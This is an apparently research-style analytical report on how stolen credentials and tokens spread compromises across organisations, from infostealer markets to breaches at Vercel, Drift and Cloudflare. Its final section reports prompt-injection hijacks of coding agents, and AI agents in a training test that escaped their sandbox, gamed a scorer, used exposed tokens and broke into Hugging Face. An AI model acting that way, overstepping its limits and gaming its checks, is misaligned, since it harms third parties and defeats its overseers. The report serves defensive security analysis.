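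*DarkGram* (2024), a study of Telegram channels used by criminals, found that among posts offering access to compromised accounts, about 88% shared passwords and 12% shared session cookies. These percentages count posts, so they don't show how many passwords or cookies each post contained.

Access to an infected computer's accounts is cheap. *Malware Finances and Operations* (Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley, 2023) found that criminals were selling access to some of the same victims whose logs others had shared on hacking forums. The median price was 5 US dollars on one market and 7 dollars on another that sold access to individual accounts. A price of a few dollars for all the accounts on a computer suggests that buyers expect to make money from only a few of those accounts.

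Before paying, buyers on the market described in *Impersonation-as-a-Service* could compare profiles by country, price, infection date, and number of browsers and cookies, but could not see detailed information about a victim. *Know Your Cybercriminal* (2023) uses sales on an invitation-only Russian market to study which profiles buyers prefer and how much price matters to them. Sales records can show which victims attract buyers, but not which accounts the buyers open afterwards.

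### How often intruders moved to linked accounts

The best evidence of how far a hijacking could spread comes from tests of account recovery, in which access to a mailbox was enough to get into accounts at 44 of 49 major sites. Someone who takes over a typical mailbox could therefore probably get into dozens of other accounts, unless second factors or login checks stopped them.

The records show far less movement between accounts than this. In the Gmail experiment, the researchers describe only one visitor who used a decoy account to reach another service. That visitor used the decoy's address to register on a forum for trading stolen payment cards, which created a new account in the imaginary owner's name but did not open an existing one. Other activity harmed outsiders without opening any further accounts. One visitor, for instance, sent blackmail messages from three of the mailboxes to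 victims of an unrelated data breach.

However, visitors to the decoy mailboxes had little opportunity to reach other accounts. The researchers filled the mailboxes with old company emails but do not describe linking them to accounts at other services. A visitor who searched for a shop or cloud account to reset would probably have found nothing current. The one case in 326 visits therefore cannot be used to estimate how often intruders use a real mailbox to get into linked accounts.

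The Facebook experiment came closer to testing spread between accounts. Of the 307 working accounts whose passwords the researchers had kept secret, 46 received friend requests or private messages from intruders. Some of these may have been attempts to take over more accounts, but the researchers' ethics rules barred them from replying to find out. Intruders also could not use the test accounts to log in to other services, so the experiment could not show whether they would have used single sign-on. Onaolapo and colleagues proposed hiding login tokens for other services in the decoys' private messages and watching what intruders did with them.

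Google's study examined real accounts linked to accounts elsewhere, but it covered only what happened inside Google's own service. If a hijacker reset a victim's password at a shop and logged in there, the login would appear in the shop's records. Measuring how far hijackings spread would require combining records from several companies or asking victims which other accounts they lost, and none of these studies did either.

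The detection methods also favour visible hijackings. Google's main sample was 575 accounts whose owners had filed recovery claims that clearly indicated a manual hijacking. An intruder who only read the mail and left would rarely prompt such a claim. Thomas and colleagues instead used Google's automatic detection, which misses an unknown number of cases. In the Gmail experiment, researchers could not see logins after somebody changed the password, when a determined intruder might have started using the account more seriously.

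These records do not allow us to calculate a ratio of observed to possible spread. The 2% is a share of searches, so it does not measure how often hijackers moved to other accounts. Many hijackers gave up after a few minutes even on the account they already had, so we also cannot assume that an intruder would open every linked account.

### How much human patience limited the spread

The amount of work involved probably explains part of the gap. Google observed five hijackers for a short time, and they seemed to treat hijacking as an office job. They started at about the same time each day, took their one-hour lunch break together and were mostly inactive at weekends. At three minutes to assess an account and another 15 to 20 to exploit it, one person could fully exploit about 20 accounts in a seven-hour day.

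Following every link from a single mailbox would take much longer. Bumiller and colleagues estimated that a typical person has held accounts at 134 services. If resetting a password and logging in takes two minutes, doing so at 100 services would take more than three hours, enough time to exploit about ten other mailboxes. A hijacker paid by results therefore has reason to look for money in the first account and then move on.

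The automation available at the time didn't remove this limit. Bursztein and colleagues describe a trade-off between how many accounts an attacker takes over and how deeply they exploit each one. Botnets controlled far more accounts than manual hijackers did, but used them all in the same simple ways, such as sending spam. A person had to read a mailbox to decide what it was worth. A language model can do this reading, so an attacker using one might be able to examine every mailbox and follow its links with little extra effort. None of these studies tested this. In the nearest example, a single network address was used to enter 93 of the Facebook decoys in one day, possibly with an automated tool. Half of the addresses were used to enter only one account.

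An automated attacker would still face other limits. Resetting many passwords sends many messages that could alert the owner, and services may block a burst of unusual logins. Fraud also depends on how quickly other people respond. The scams that Google studied usually needed at least two rounds of emails with one of the owner's contacts, which could take a day or two however fast the attacker worked. Copying private data doesn't require a reply, so automation would probably increase break-ins and data theft more than it increases fraud.

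## Breaches in which stolen tokens spread between organisations

Google could not see what hijackers did after they left its service. But when an intruder moves from one company into another, each company may publish a report on its part of the breach. Readers can combine these reports to trace the intruder's path from the first stolen credential to the last system entered.

Two of the breaches below ran through tools that customers had connected to their accounts: a workspace for AI agents and a chat agent for company websites. The intruders broke into the companies that ran these tools and copied the tokens stored there, so they didn't need to trick the tools themselves. How far an intruder can reach through a hosted agent therefore depends partly on how well the vendor protects its servers, which users can rarely check.

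### From an AI workspace to Vercel's customers

Vercel hosts websites and applications for software developers. The breach it disclosed on 19 April 2026 began at Context.ai, a small AI company. In June 2025, Context.ai had launched a workspace where AI agents built documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work Google account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

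In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in the servers it rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). It blocked the intruder, hired the security company CrowdStrike to investigate, warned one affected customer and shut the servers down. It learned only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also copied users' OAuth tokens, which the shutdown did not disable.

Vercel (2026) and Context.ai describe the rest of the route:

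1. A stolen OAuth token let the intruder into the employee's account at Google Workspace, Google's mail and document service for companies.
2. From there, the intruder got into the employee's Vercel account.
3. That account led to an internal Vercel environment.
4. Inside Vercel's systems, the intruder listed and decrypted customers' environment variables. These are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often include API keys and database passwords.

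Vercel has not explained how the intruder got from the Google account into its systems. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) suggests the intruder used single sign-on, credentials found in the employee's mail or documents, or another connected tool. Prevention depends on the route, because removing passwords from a mailbox would not stop an intruder who used single sign-on.

Vercel customers could mark an environment variable as sensitive, which prevented anyone from reading its value back. Vercel initially said it had no evidence that the intruder had accessed any of these values (The Hacker News, 2026). It removed that statement from the final version of its bulletin, which still describes the compromised variables as non-sensitive.

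Encryption alone did not protect variables without the sensitive setting. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said the company encrypted all customers' variables in storage, according to Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool*. However, Vercel's systems could decrypt ordinary variables for display, and the intruder had enough access to make the systems do so. The sensitive setting protected values better because it removed the ability to read them.

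Customers had to mark each variable as sensitive themselves, so anyone who overlooked the setting had less protection. On 20 April, Vercel said it would make new variables sensitive by default. That default does not change existing variables, and Vercel told customers to replace any secrets stored in variables they had not marked as sensitive. It also warned that deleting a project was not enough, because the keys stored in it would still work at other services.

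### Where the Vercel chain ended

The intruder could have done much more damage by tampering with software that Vercel publishes. One of its products, Next.js, has more than 9 million downloads a week, according to CyberScoop's *Vercel attack fallout expands to more customers and third-party systems*. Vercel checked its packages with GitHub, Microsoft, the package registry npm and the security company Socket, and found no tampering. Vercel does not say whether the intruder lacked the necessary credentials or did not try.

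It is less clear whether the intruder also entered customers' own systems. Trend Micro says a single project commonly has 10 to 30 environment variables, so a company with 50 projects could have 500 to 1,500 credentials on the platform, but there is little evidence that the intruder used them. One customer said that OpenAI had warned them on 10 April about a leaked key that existed only in Vercel. If so, the key had already leaked nine days before Vercel disclosed the breach. Trend Micro stresses that this is a single public report.

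Vercel has never said how many customers the breach affected. It first identified a "limited subset" and then, after searching more of its logs, a few more accounts. It closed the incident on 16 October 2026. Context.ai did not say how many of its users lost tokens either, although Vercel warned that the theft could affect hundreds of users across many organisations.

Someone using the name of the criminal group ShinyHunters offered data from the Vercel breach for $2 million and claimed to have source code and access keys. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, thought the seller was probably an impostor, according to CyberScoop's *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats*. The seller's claims are therefore weak evidence of how far the intruder got.

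### How the account of the breach changed

Trend Micro first dated the start of the breach to June 2024, which implied that the intruder had gone unnoticed for 22 months. On 21 April 2026 it corrected the start date to February 2026, which reduced that period to about two months. It also withdrew its claim that customer secrets were exposed across the whole platform, because the intruder needed separate access to each customer team.

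The February date comes from Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026). Hudson Rock, which sells data about infostealer infections, found a log from the computer of a Context.ai employee who had been downloading cheats for the game Roblox. The log contained Google Workspace credentials, logins for several developer services and a Context.ai support account. This was the only infection at Context.ai in Hudson Rock's database, and Hudson Rock concluded that the intruder very probably got in through it.

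That is a reasonable inference but not proof. Context.ai does not mention an infected computer in its statement, yet Trend Micro lists the infection as confirmed and cites that statement as one of its sources. Hudson Rock had obtained the data more than a month before the breach became public. It argues that revoking the credentials immediately would have prevented the breach, but this is true only if the intruder used those credentials.

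Vercel also changed how it described some of the affected customers. TechRadar's *Vercel identifies more accounts 'with evidence of prior compromise' exposed* quotes wording that could suggest an earlier breach of Vercel itself. Vercel's bulletin now says these accounts appear unrelated to the April incident and the compromises do not seem to have started on Vercel's systems.

As a possible explanation, Rauch said that malware was searching people's computers for keys to Vercel and other services, and that Vercel's logs repeatedly showed someone using such keys to list non-sensitive variables very quickly. Someone who stole a key directly from a developer's machine could therefore do this without going through Context.ai and Google.

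Rauch also strongly suspected that the April intruder had used AI to work faster. If so, the breach would be an example of automation removing the limits set by human patience, described in the previous section. But Vercel has not published measurements of the intruder's speed, and Trend Micro notes that ordinary scripts could account for some of it.

### From a chat agent to hundreds of companies

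Salesloft sells software for sales teams, including Drift, a chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where companies keep customer records and support requests. Drift stored the OAuth tokens for these connections, so an intruder who got into its servers could take many companies' tokens at once.

Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises an investigation by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. Between March and June 2025, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where they downloaded code, looked for secrets and added a guest user. They then entered Drift's AWS environment, copied customers' OAuth tokens and used them to read data through the customers' Drift connections.

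When The Hacker News (2025) covered the findings that September, nobody had established how the intruder first got into the GitHub account. Mandiant's final summary mentions that the intruder used Salesloft's personal access tokens, but not where the intruder got them. As with Context.ai, the published attack chain may therefore be missing its first step.

The thefts from Salesforce took place from about 8 to 18 August. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025), Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google report that the intruder searched the stolen data for cloud keys, passwords and database tokens. They conclude that the intruder's main purpose was to harvest credentials.

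One of the victims was Cloudflare, which runs a large network that delivers and protects websites. Its logs allowed Cloudflare (2025) to reconstruct the theft in detail:

| Date in August 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 | The intruder logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce data with a stolen Drift credential |
| 13–16 | They studied how Cloudflare had organised its data and counted the support cases |
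| 17 | They copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the copying job |
| 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens for all customers |
| 23 | Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare about the theft |
| 26–29 | Cloudflare searched the stolen text and replaced its own API tokens as it found them |

Customers sometimes paste passwords or keys into support requests. Cloudflare does not ask for these, but it found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced all of them and saw no suspicious use.

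The first assessment of the Drift theft was too narrow. Salesloft said that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Because many services reset passwords by email, the intruder could have used those mailboxes to get into many other accounts, though Google does not report that this happened.

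### What limited the Drift theft

Some barriers limited the intruder's access. The email tokens gave access only to mailboxes whose owners had connected them to Drift, not to other accounts at the same company. Mandiant confirmed that Salesloft had separated its main sales platform from Drift, and found only limited reconnaissance on the main platform. At Cloudflare, the intruder took text from support cases but no attachments, and did not get into any other system.

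The security company Sophos also used Drift, but Sophos (2025) says the company had never connected Drift directly to Salesforce. Its subsidiary Secureworks had shut down Drift and all its connections in April, four months before the thefts. Because neither company had this connection at the time, both avoided losing Salesforce data through it without having to detect the intruder.

Salesloft could revoke the OAuth tokens centrally by replacing the keys that identified Drift to other services. But some customers had connected Drift to other applications with API keys, which they had to revoke themselves in those applications. A customer who missed the notice could have left a stolen key working.

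### Okta's support files and Cloudflare's missed credentials

Cloudflare had been through a similar breach two years earlier. In the autumn of 2023, an intruder got into the customer support system of Okta, an identity provider used by many companies, and viewed files customers had uploaded with support requests. One of these files, from a Cloudflare employee, contained a session token.

The intruder used that token to enter Cloudflare's systems on 18 October and compromised two employees' Okta accounts. Cloudflare says it noticed the intrusion more than 24 hours before Okta warned it about the breach. The security company BeyondTrust had first reported a problem to Okta on 2 October, and Cloudflare criticised Okta because the intruder could still access the support system after that.

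Shortly afterwards, Cloudflare wrote that its team had quickly identified the "complete scope of compromise" and contained it. This was wrong, because the Okta breach had also exposed thousands of other Cloudflare credentials, four of which Cloudflare had failed to replace, according to CRN's *Cloudflare Discloses ‘Limited’ Impact From Okta Breach*. Okta said it had advised customers on 19 October to rotate their credentials.

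Infosecurity Magazine's *Cloudflare Suffers Breach After Failing to Rotate Stolen Okta Credentials* lists what the four credentials opened:

- A token for the workplace assistant Moveworks gave remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian system, which hosted its internal documentation.
- An account for the planning tool Smartsheet had administrator rights in Jira, the Atlassian program that Cloudflare used to track bugs.
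- Another account gave access to the system for managing source code.
- The last opened an AWS environment that had no customer data and no connection to Cloudflare's global network.

Programs used these credentials, but Cloudflare had wrongly believed they were no longer in use. Lack of use is a poor reason to leave a credential in place, because a thief can still use it. Unused credentials would also have been the easiest to revoke, since revoking them should not interrupt anyone's work.

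An intruder began exploring Cloudflare's systems with the four credentials on 14 November and read internal wikis and the bug database until 17 November. InfoQ (2024) reports that the intruder returned on 22 November and set up lasting access to the Atlassian server. They also tried and failed to reach a server connected to a São Paulo data centre that was not yet in use. Cloudflare says in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that it ended all of the intruder's access on 24 November.

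An independent review by CrowdStrike found that the intruder had not compromised any customer data or systems. InfoQ attributes this to Cloudflare's access controls, firewall rules and other internal checks. Cloudflare believed the intruder worked for a government and wanted lasting access to its global network. If so, the intruder did not get that access, although four missed credentials gave them ten days inside the company.

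### Harvests from developers' machines

In these breaches, intruders moved from one company to the next by hand or with their own scripts. Attackers can also put malicious code into a software package and collect credentials from every machine that installs it. Two campaigns show how much this code can collect.

In 2025, attackers published tampered versions of Nx, a tool that developers use to build software. The malicious versions collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer machines, according to Ganesan. They also used AI tools already installed on the machines to search for secrets. Any program running as the developer could already read the credentials on disk, so the AI tools may have made the search easier but did not give the attackers new access.

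The Shai-Hulud worm spread by itself. It stole GitHub and npm tokens, then used the npm tokens to insert copies of itself into packages the victims maintained. Anyone who installed one of those packages could become the next victim. Ganesan identifies the underlying weakness as long-lived publishing tokens that worked from any machine.

In data from the worm's second wave, GitGuardian (2026) found 33,185 unique secrets from 6,943 infected machines. About 59% of the machines, or roughly 4,100, were build servers, which automatically test and publish software. Cleaning up only employees' laptops would have missed more than half of the machines in this sample.

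GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, does not say how many of the 33,185 secrets still worked when the worm took them. The average of almost five per machine cannot be compared directly with the Nx figure, because the two counts may define a secret differently and the second covers many more build servers. Neither figure shows how many accounts the attackers went on to enter.

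As in the Los Alamos model, a worm like this keeps spreading only if each infected machine leads, on average, to more than one new infection. A machine with no publishing token would add none, but a token for a popular package could push the average far above one. Neither source gives an average, so we cannot tell from their figures how close the worm was to dying out or what would have stopped it.

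### Comparing the chains

The table counts each system the intruder entered as one step. The count for Vercel starts with Context.ai's servers because the infection at Context.ai remains unproven.

| | Vercel, 2026 | Drift, 2025 | Okta and Cloudflare, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Four: Context.ai's servers, a Google account, a Vercel account, an internal Vercel environment | Three: Salesloft's GitHub account, Drift's servers, customers' data | Two: Okta's support system, Cloudflare's systems |
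| What carried the intruder between companies | An OAuth token | OAuth tokens | A session token, then four credentials used by programs |
| What the credentials permitted | "Allow All" access to one employee's Google account | Data that customers had opened to Drift | Two employees' accounts, then mainly internal documentation and bug reports |
| Time until someone cut off access | Not published | 12 days from the first known thefts | 37 days from the first known entry |
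| Organisations affected | Vercel and an undisclosed number of its customers | Hundreds | Cloudflare and some other Okta customers |

The longest chain did not affect the most organisations, as far as we can tell from the published numbers. Drift's chain was shorter than Vercel's but reached hundreds of companies, because a single vendor stored tokens for all of them. In an account access graph, Drift would be one vertex with arrows to hundreds of others. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of reach without the number of accounts each step opens.

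A stolen key can be costly even if attackers don't use it to reach another system. Attackers stole an API key from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and used about $600,000 worth of AI credits, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026). A later campaign against METR failed to reach its internal data. A spending limit on the key would have reduced the loss, but separating METR's internal systems would not have.

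A narrower permission might have ended the Vercel chain at its second step, because the intruder probably needed broad access to the employee's Google account to get further. Drift's Salesforce tokens were narrower but still let the intruder read free text, where customers had put working credentials. Limiting an agent to reading support requests would not help unless someone also removed the secrets from those requests.

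None of the reports gives an expiry date for the stolen tokens, so we know only that they still worked when the intruders used them. The four credentials Cloudflare missed still worked 27 days after the intruder's first known entry. Other credentials can last for years. GitGuardian reports that 64% of the secrets it confirmed as valid in 2022 were still valid in January 2026.

Revocation can also come too late even when it takes only days. At Cloudflare in 2025, the intruder copied the support cases about four and a half days after first logging in. Revoking the token during that time would have prevented the theft. Salesloft revoked it three days after the theft, which stopped the intruder from returning but could not recover the data. The copying took only minutes, so an intruder who skipped the preparation would have left almost no time to react.

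The theft also exposed a second set of credentials that needed revoking, the 104 API tokens. The intruder had them from 17 August, but Cloudflare did not start replacing them until at least nine days later. A leak from an agent creates the same problem, because replacing the agent's own token does not revoke the other credentials that the agent or an intruder could read with it.

Victims often learned from others what they had lost. Context.ai learned about its stolen tokens through Vercel, and Cloudflare learned about the Drift theft from Salesforce and Salesloft. In the Okta breach, Cloudflare itself detected the intruder but misjudged which credentials were exposed. A complete list of the credentials each connected tool could read would probably have shortened the delay in all three cases.

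### What case reports leave out

We cannot calculate from these cases how often a stolen token leads to another organisation, because we do not know how many tokens intruders stole in total, including those that had expired, that gave access to nothing useful or that the intruders ignored. Companies rarely publish reports about thefts of tokens like these, and many probably never notice them.

Failed attempts sometimes become public because a later attack succeeds. On 9 August 2025, three days before accessing Cloudflare's Salesforce data, the Drift intruder tested an invalid Cloudflare API token. Cloudflare does not know where the token came from, and would have had little reason to write about it if the intruder had not come back. Similarly, Vercel found unrelated compromises of its customers while investigating its own breach.

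Even in a well-known breach, most victims may say nothing publicly. When The Hacker News covered Mandiant's findings in September 2025, only 22 companies had publicly confirmed that the Drift theft affected them. If "hundreds" of victims means at least 200, at most 11% had done so. Companies that disclose a breach may also differ from those that do not, for instance by having better logs or stricter legal duties to tell customers.

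The last breaches in a chain are especially hard to observe. Cloudflare could check whether anyone had used its own 104 tokens, but support requests may also have contained passwords for other companies' systems, and Cloudflare could not monitor those systems. It expected the intruder to use the stolen data to attack customers. If an attack came months later, the victim might never connect it to an old support request.

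Companies also have reasons to describe a breach as narrowly as the evidence allows. A finding of "no evidence" of access is only as reliable as the logs behind it. Cloudflare could reconstruct the Drift theft because other logs survived after the intruder deleted the job used to copy the data. A smaller company without such logs might have believed it had lost nothing.

Thefts of this kind were still happening in late 2026. Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, reports new disclosures from three companies and describes hackers stealing tokens for AI services to use the models without paying. A growing number of disclosures could mean more thefts, better detection or more willingness to publish. The services that issue tokens can better measure the rate of theft, since they can see how many leaked tokens someone later tries to use.

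## Incidents in which AI agents found or used credentials

In the breaches described so far, intruders copied tokens from companies that ran agents or, as with the tampered Nx packages, used AI tools to search machines where their own code was already running. In other cases, an agent itself leaked a secret or logged in with one it had found. Some of these agents followed text that a stranger had planted, some were trying to complete a task, and some were used by criminals or spies. The right defence depends on the cause, because filtering out planted text doesn't stop an agent that looks for credentials when it gets stuck on a task.

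### Planted text

In 2025, a coding agent connected to GitHub through MCP read an issue (a bug report or request) in a public repository. According to Ganesan, text in the issue caused the agent to read the user's private repositories and publish their contents in a public pull request (a proposed code change).

The agent already held one token that covered every repository the user could reach, so it did not have to find a credential. Ganesan identifies this broad access as the root cause. The issue gave a stranger a way to use access the token already had. If the token had covered only the public repository, the agent would have had nothing private to publish.

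The token itself never leaked, so revoking it could not undo the damage. Any working keys stored in the private repositories would also have become public, and the owner would have had to find and replace each one.

In a 2026 case known as "Comment and Control", AI agents ran on build servers, which often hold the secrets needed to publish software. A pull request title was enough to hijack several of these agents, which then leaked the secrets through the code host. Blocking unfamiliar websites would not have prevented the leak, because the agents needed the code host for their work.

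Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a tool that runs Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on GitHub's build servers. The tool could expose secrets when the agent processed untrusted content, but Microsoft does not report that anyone stole secrets this way. Ganesan's summaries of the two earlier cases do not include the victims' names or the number of secrets stolen, so they show that these routes work but not how often attackers use them.

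Thefts of this kind may also be hard to notice because, as Ganesan points out, services cannot distinguish an agent's actions from its user's. In the GitHub case, the logs would presumably have recorded the owner's token reading the owner's repositories, which looks normal.

The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes DUSTMAKER, malware that one criminal group has used since April 2026 to steal credentials, especially from build servers. The malware tampers with the workspaces of AI coding assistants and uses prompt injection to get around defences.

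### Credentials found in pursuit of a task

An agent can also misuse a credential when no attacker is involved. On 13 May 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training needed a file it could not find. It searched Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, and tried to get the file with a user's token that was already exposed on the internet. On 26 May, other agents found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that the 26 May incident was connected to the much larger intrusion in July.

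That intrusion began during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards in its products. The agents escaped their test environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has since released.

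OpenAI says the agents did this because they were looking for solutions to the test. The research groups METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' messages and recorded reasoning, and concluded that the agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the tasks as intended. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the two groups say the agents' main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into accepting those answers.

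In both accounts, the credentials served a goal unrelated to their owners. Task difficulty also seems to have mattered. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. An owner therefore cannot assume that an agent will leave a credential alone just because its task does not require one.

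OpenAI's technical report gives an unusually detailed record of which credentials the agents obtained:

| Date in July 2026 | What the agents obtained | What it gave them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 users' credentials, from a public dataset | Permission to add material to Hugging Face through those accounts |
| 11 | A credential for Hugging Face's internal systems, through a software flaw | Data from those systems, including keys to cloud storage |
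| Night of 11–12 | A secret for the tool that manages access to groups of servers | A list of about 54 destinations and a read-only administrator's view of one group |
| 11–13 | VPN credentials | A way past the network restrictions around the company's code |
| 13 | A key to the company's code repositories | The ability to read code and change a private repository |

By the end, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets for the live service. They had also downloaded four private code repositories and taken credentials for the company's VPN, cloud, code and messaging systems. They went from one worker to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

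Much of this resembles the identity snowballs that Dunagan and colleagues modelled in 2009, in which an intruder uses credentials found on each machine to enter others. The agents also obtained signing material that Hugging Face used to issue its own tokens, and forged a token that opened a private 731 MB file in one user's account. An inventory that lists only existing tokens would not show that an intruder could create new ones.

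The first public account, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), was published three days after the intrusion ended. It reported access to only a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company was still investigating whether the intruder had reached partner or customer data, and it did not yet know that the agents belonged to OpenAI.

### What held at Hugging Face

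One agent obtained temporary credentials for a production server, but they only let it read information about that server and its workload. Hugging Face's systems denied the agent's attempts to list other parts of the system or read stored secrets. This is good evidence that a narrow credential can limit an agent's reach even when the agent keeps trying.

However, the credential's narrow scope did not stop the wider intrusion, because other agents had found broader credentials. A company that restricts most of its credentials can still suffer serious damage through the few it leaves unrestricted.

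On 20 July, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, so they no longer worked. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and verified that its published software was clean. One agent changed a private code repository and proposed merging the change, but nobody merged or released it.

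Replacing the credentials at one company does not deal with copies left elsewhere. On 19 July, agents in a separate test run, using a different OpenAI model, found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a shared storage system inside OpenAI. They used it to give themselves administrator access again. Cancelling the earlier agents' tokens would not have been enough to keep agents out, because anyone with the signing key could make new tokens. Kenney and colleagues had warned that secrets spread into logs and stored files.

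### Why the case does not measure credentials alone

The agents relied heavily on software flaws at Hugging Face. The 14 users' credentials gave them access to those users' accounts and let them upload data. To reach the company's own servers, the agents had to exploit flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets. After that, they used further flaws as well as credentials they found. The count of 41 workers therefore reflects both flaws and credentials, and we cannot separate their effects using the published record.

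These agents also had more than read access. They uploaded files, ran commands and created new workloads. A read-only agent could have found and leaked the 14 credentials in the public dataset, but not used them to upload anything.

This test is also a poor guide to how often commercial agents would behave the same way. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and software used in its products. The result is preliminary and comes from the company whose agents caused the incident, but it suggests that a model's instructions and surrounding software greatly affect how likely it is to do this.

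A smaller incident followed in the autumn, when a security researcher was testing AI models with ARTEX, a tool in which agents carry out penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses). One agent left its test environment and got into an internal sales application at WorkOS, which makes tools for software developers. WorkOS said the contact was unintended, according to *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Zorz, 2026).

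The researcher deleted the customer data the agent had obtained. WorkOS blocked internet access to its internal tools and replaced the credentials for connected services. The published account does not describe the agent using a stolen credential, so the case is further evidence that agents can go beyond a test, but not evidence about credentials.

### Agents sent to look for secrets

ARTEX, published on 26 July 2026, lets a user set a goal in plain language, and its agents plan and carry out the steps. Attackers began using it within weeks. Its author later withdrew the code, but people had already made more than 12,000 copies.

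Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that agents searched public code on GitHub for working OAuth application secrets. An application uses such a secret to prove its identity to a login system, so anyone who has a copy can act as the application. Because no person is involved in the login, an employee's second factor offers no protection.

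The agents used the secrets that still worked to enter organisations' Microsoft cloud accounts, where they stole more secrets, storage keys and keys to AI services. According to Jones (2026), in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets*, Microsoft saw these logins come from a single network address, starting on 28 October. In one case, the intruders also copied data and used the victim's AI services.

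The owner then has to replace both the secret that first leaked and the keys copied from inside the account, as was necessary after the Drift theft.

Attackers can use AI agents to search for secrets without special software. GitGuardian counted about 45 attack tools built on AI agents, including copies and variants, and only four came with a secrets scanner that the agent could use. The others relied on general abilities such as running commands and reading web pages, Dwayne McDaniel of GitGuardian writes in *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), a sponsored article in Help Net Security. Ordinary coding agents have those abilities too, so removing a secrets scanner from one would do little to stop it finding credentials if someone hijacked it.

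State-backed groups have used ARTEX in a similar way. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes how a group Microsoft calls Storm-0940 used ARTEX to speed up an attack involving ConnectWise, a software supplier, and then abused application credentials at organisations using Microsoft 365. Zorz reports that the group tried to log in to accounts at more than 2,250 organisations. Another group with links to China used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days.

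These figures count attempts and targets, so the number of successful break-ins may be much lower. Google's largest figure instead counts compromised credentials. Google found that a criminal group's agents had compromised thousands of them in under six hours, but The Hacker News does not report how many accounts the group then entered.

### Speed

Published accounts give several durations for intrusions that involved AI agents, but with different start and end points. The table includes two earlier cases without AI agents for comparison.

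| Case | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ARTEX intrusion, 2026 | Agent begins searching GitHub | Agent begins copying stored secrets | 5 minutes |
| Some ARTEX intrusions reported by the FBI, 2026 | Attackers choose a target | They gain privileged access | Under 3 hours |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Agents run code in one worker | They have administrator-level access to several groups of servers | Under 13 hours |
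| Google's phishing experiment, published in 2014 | Researchers enter a fake login on a phishing page | Hijackers have tried half of the logins | 7 hours |
| Cloudflare's data in the Drift theft, 2025 | Intruder first logs in | Intruder copies the support cases | About four and a half days |

In the five-minute case, the agent's first requests for stored secrets failed because of a technical error. It corrected the requests without human help and succeeded about 28 seconds later. A person might have needed to read the documentation first.

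Attackers could already copy data quickly before agents, as the Drift theft showed. Agents seem to save them the most time during preparation, which is also when a defender has the best chance of noticing the intruder and revoking the credential.

McDaniel argues that the time between a leak and its first abuse has changed. The five-minute figure does not establish this, because it is counted from when the agent began searching, not from when the secret became public. The secret may have been on GitHub for months, and according to GitGuardian's own figures, many secrets keep working for years. For secrets that old, it makes little difference whether an attacker needs five minutes or a day to find them.

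Speed matters more once someone has logged in. A company that takes a few hours to respond to a warning might have stopped the Drift intruder before the theft, but would have been too late in the five-minute case.

### Persistence

Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face recorded about 17,600 actions by the agents and said that most of them failed, but that together they gradually opened a path. The agents rarely gave up on a task. OpenAI also found that the longer it let them work, the more likely they were to probe their environment and join the message board.

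A simple calculation shows why this matters. If each attempt has a probability p of working and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 10% of the time, and at least one of 3,000 about 95% of the time. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but in practice an agent that learns from an error improves its chances, while repeating a blocked request does not help. Still, the calculation shows how an intruder who can keep trying after thousands of failures may find a route that most people would abandon.

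Many of the human hijackers in Google's study soon gave up on a mailbox, but agents make it much easier to keep trying. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that attacks at this speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". The company noted that agents can test more paths and replace failed ones faster.

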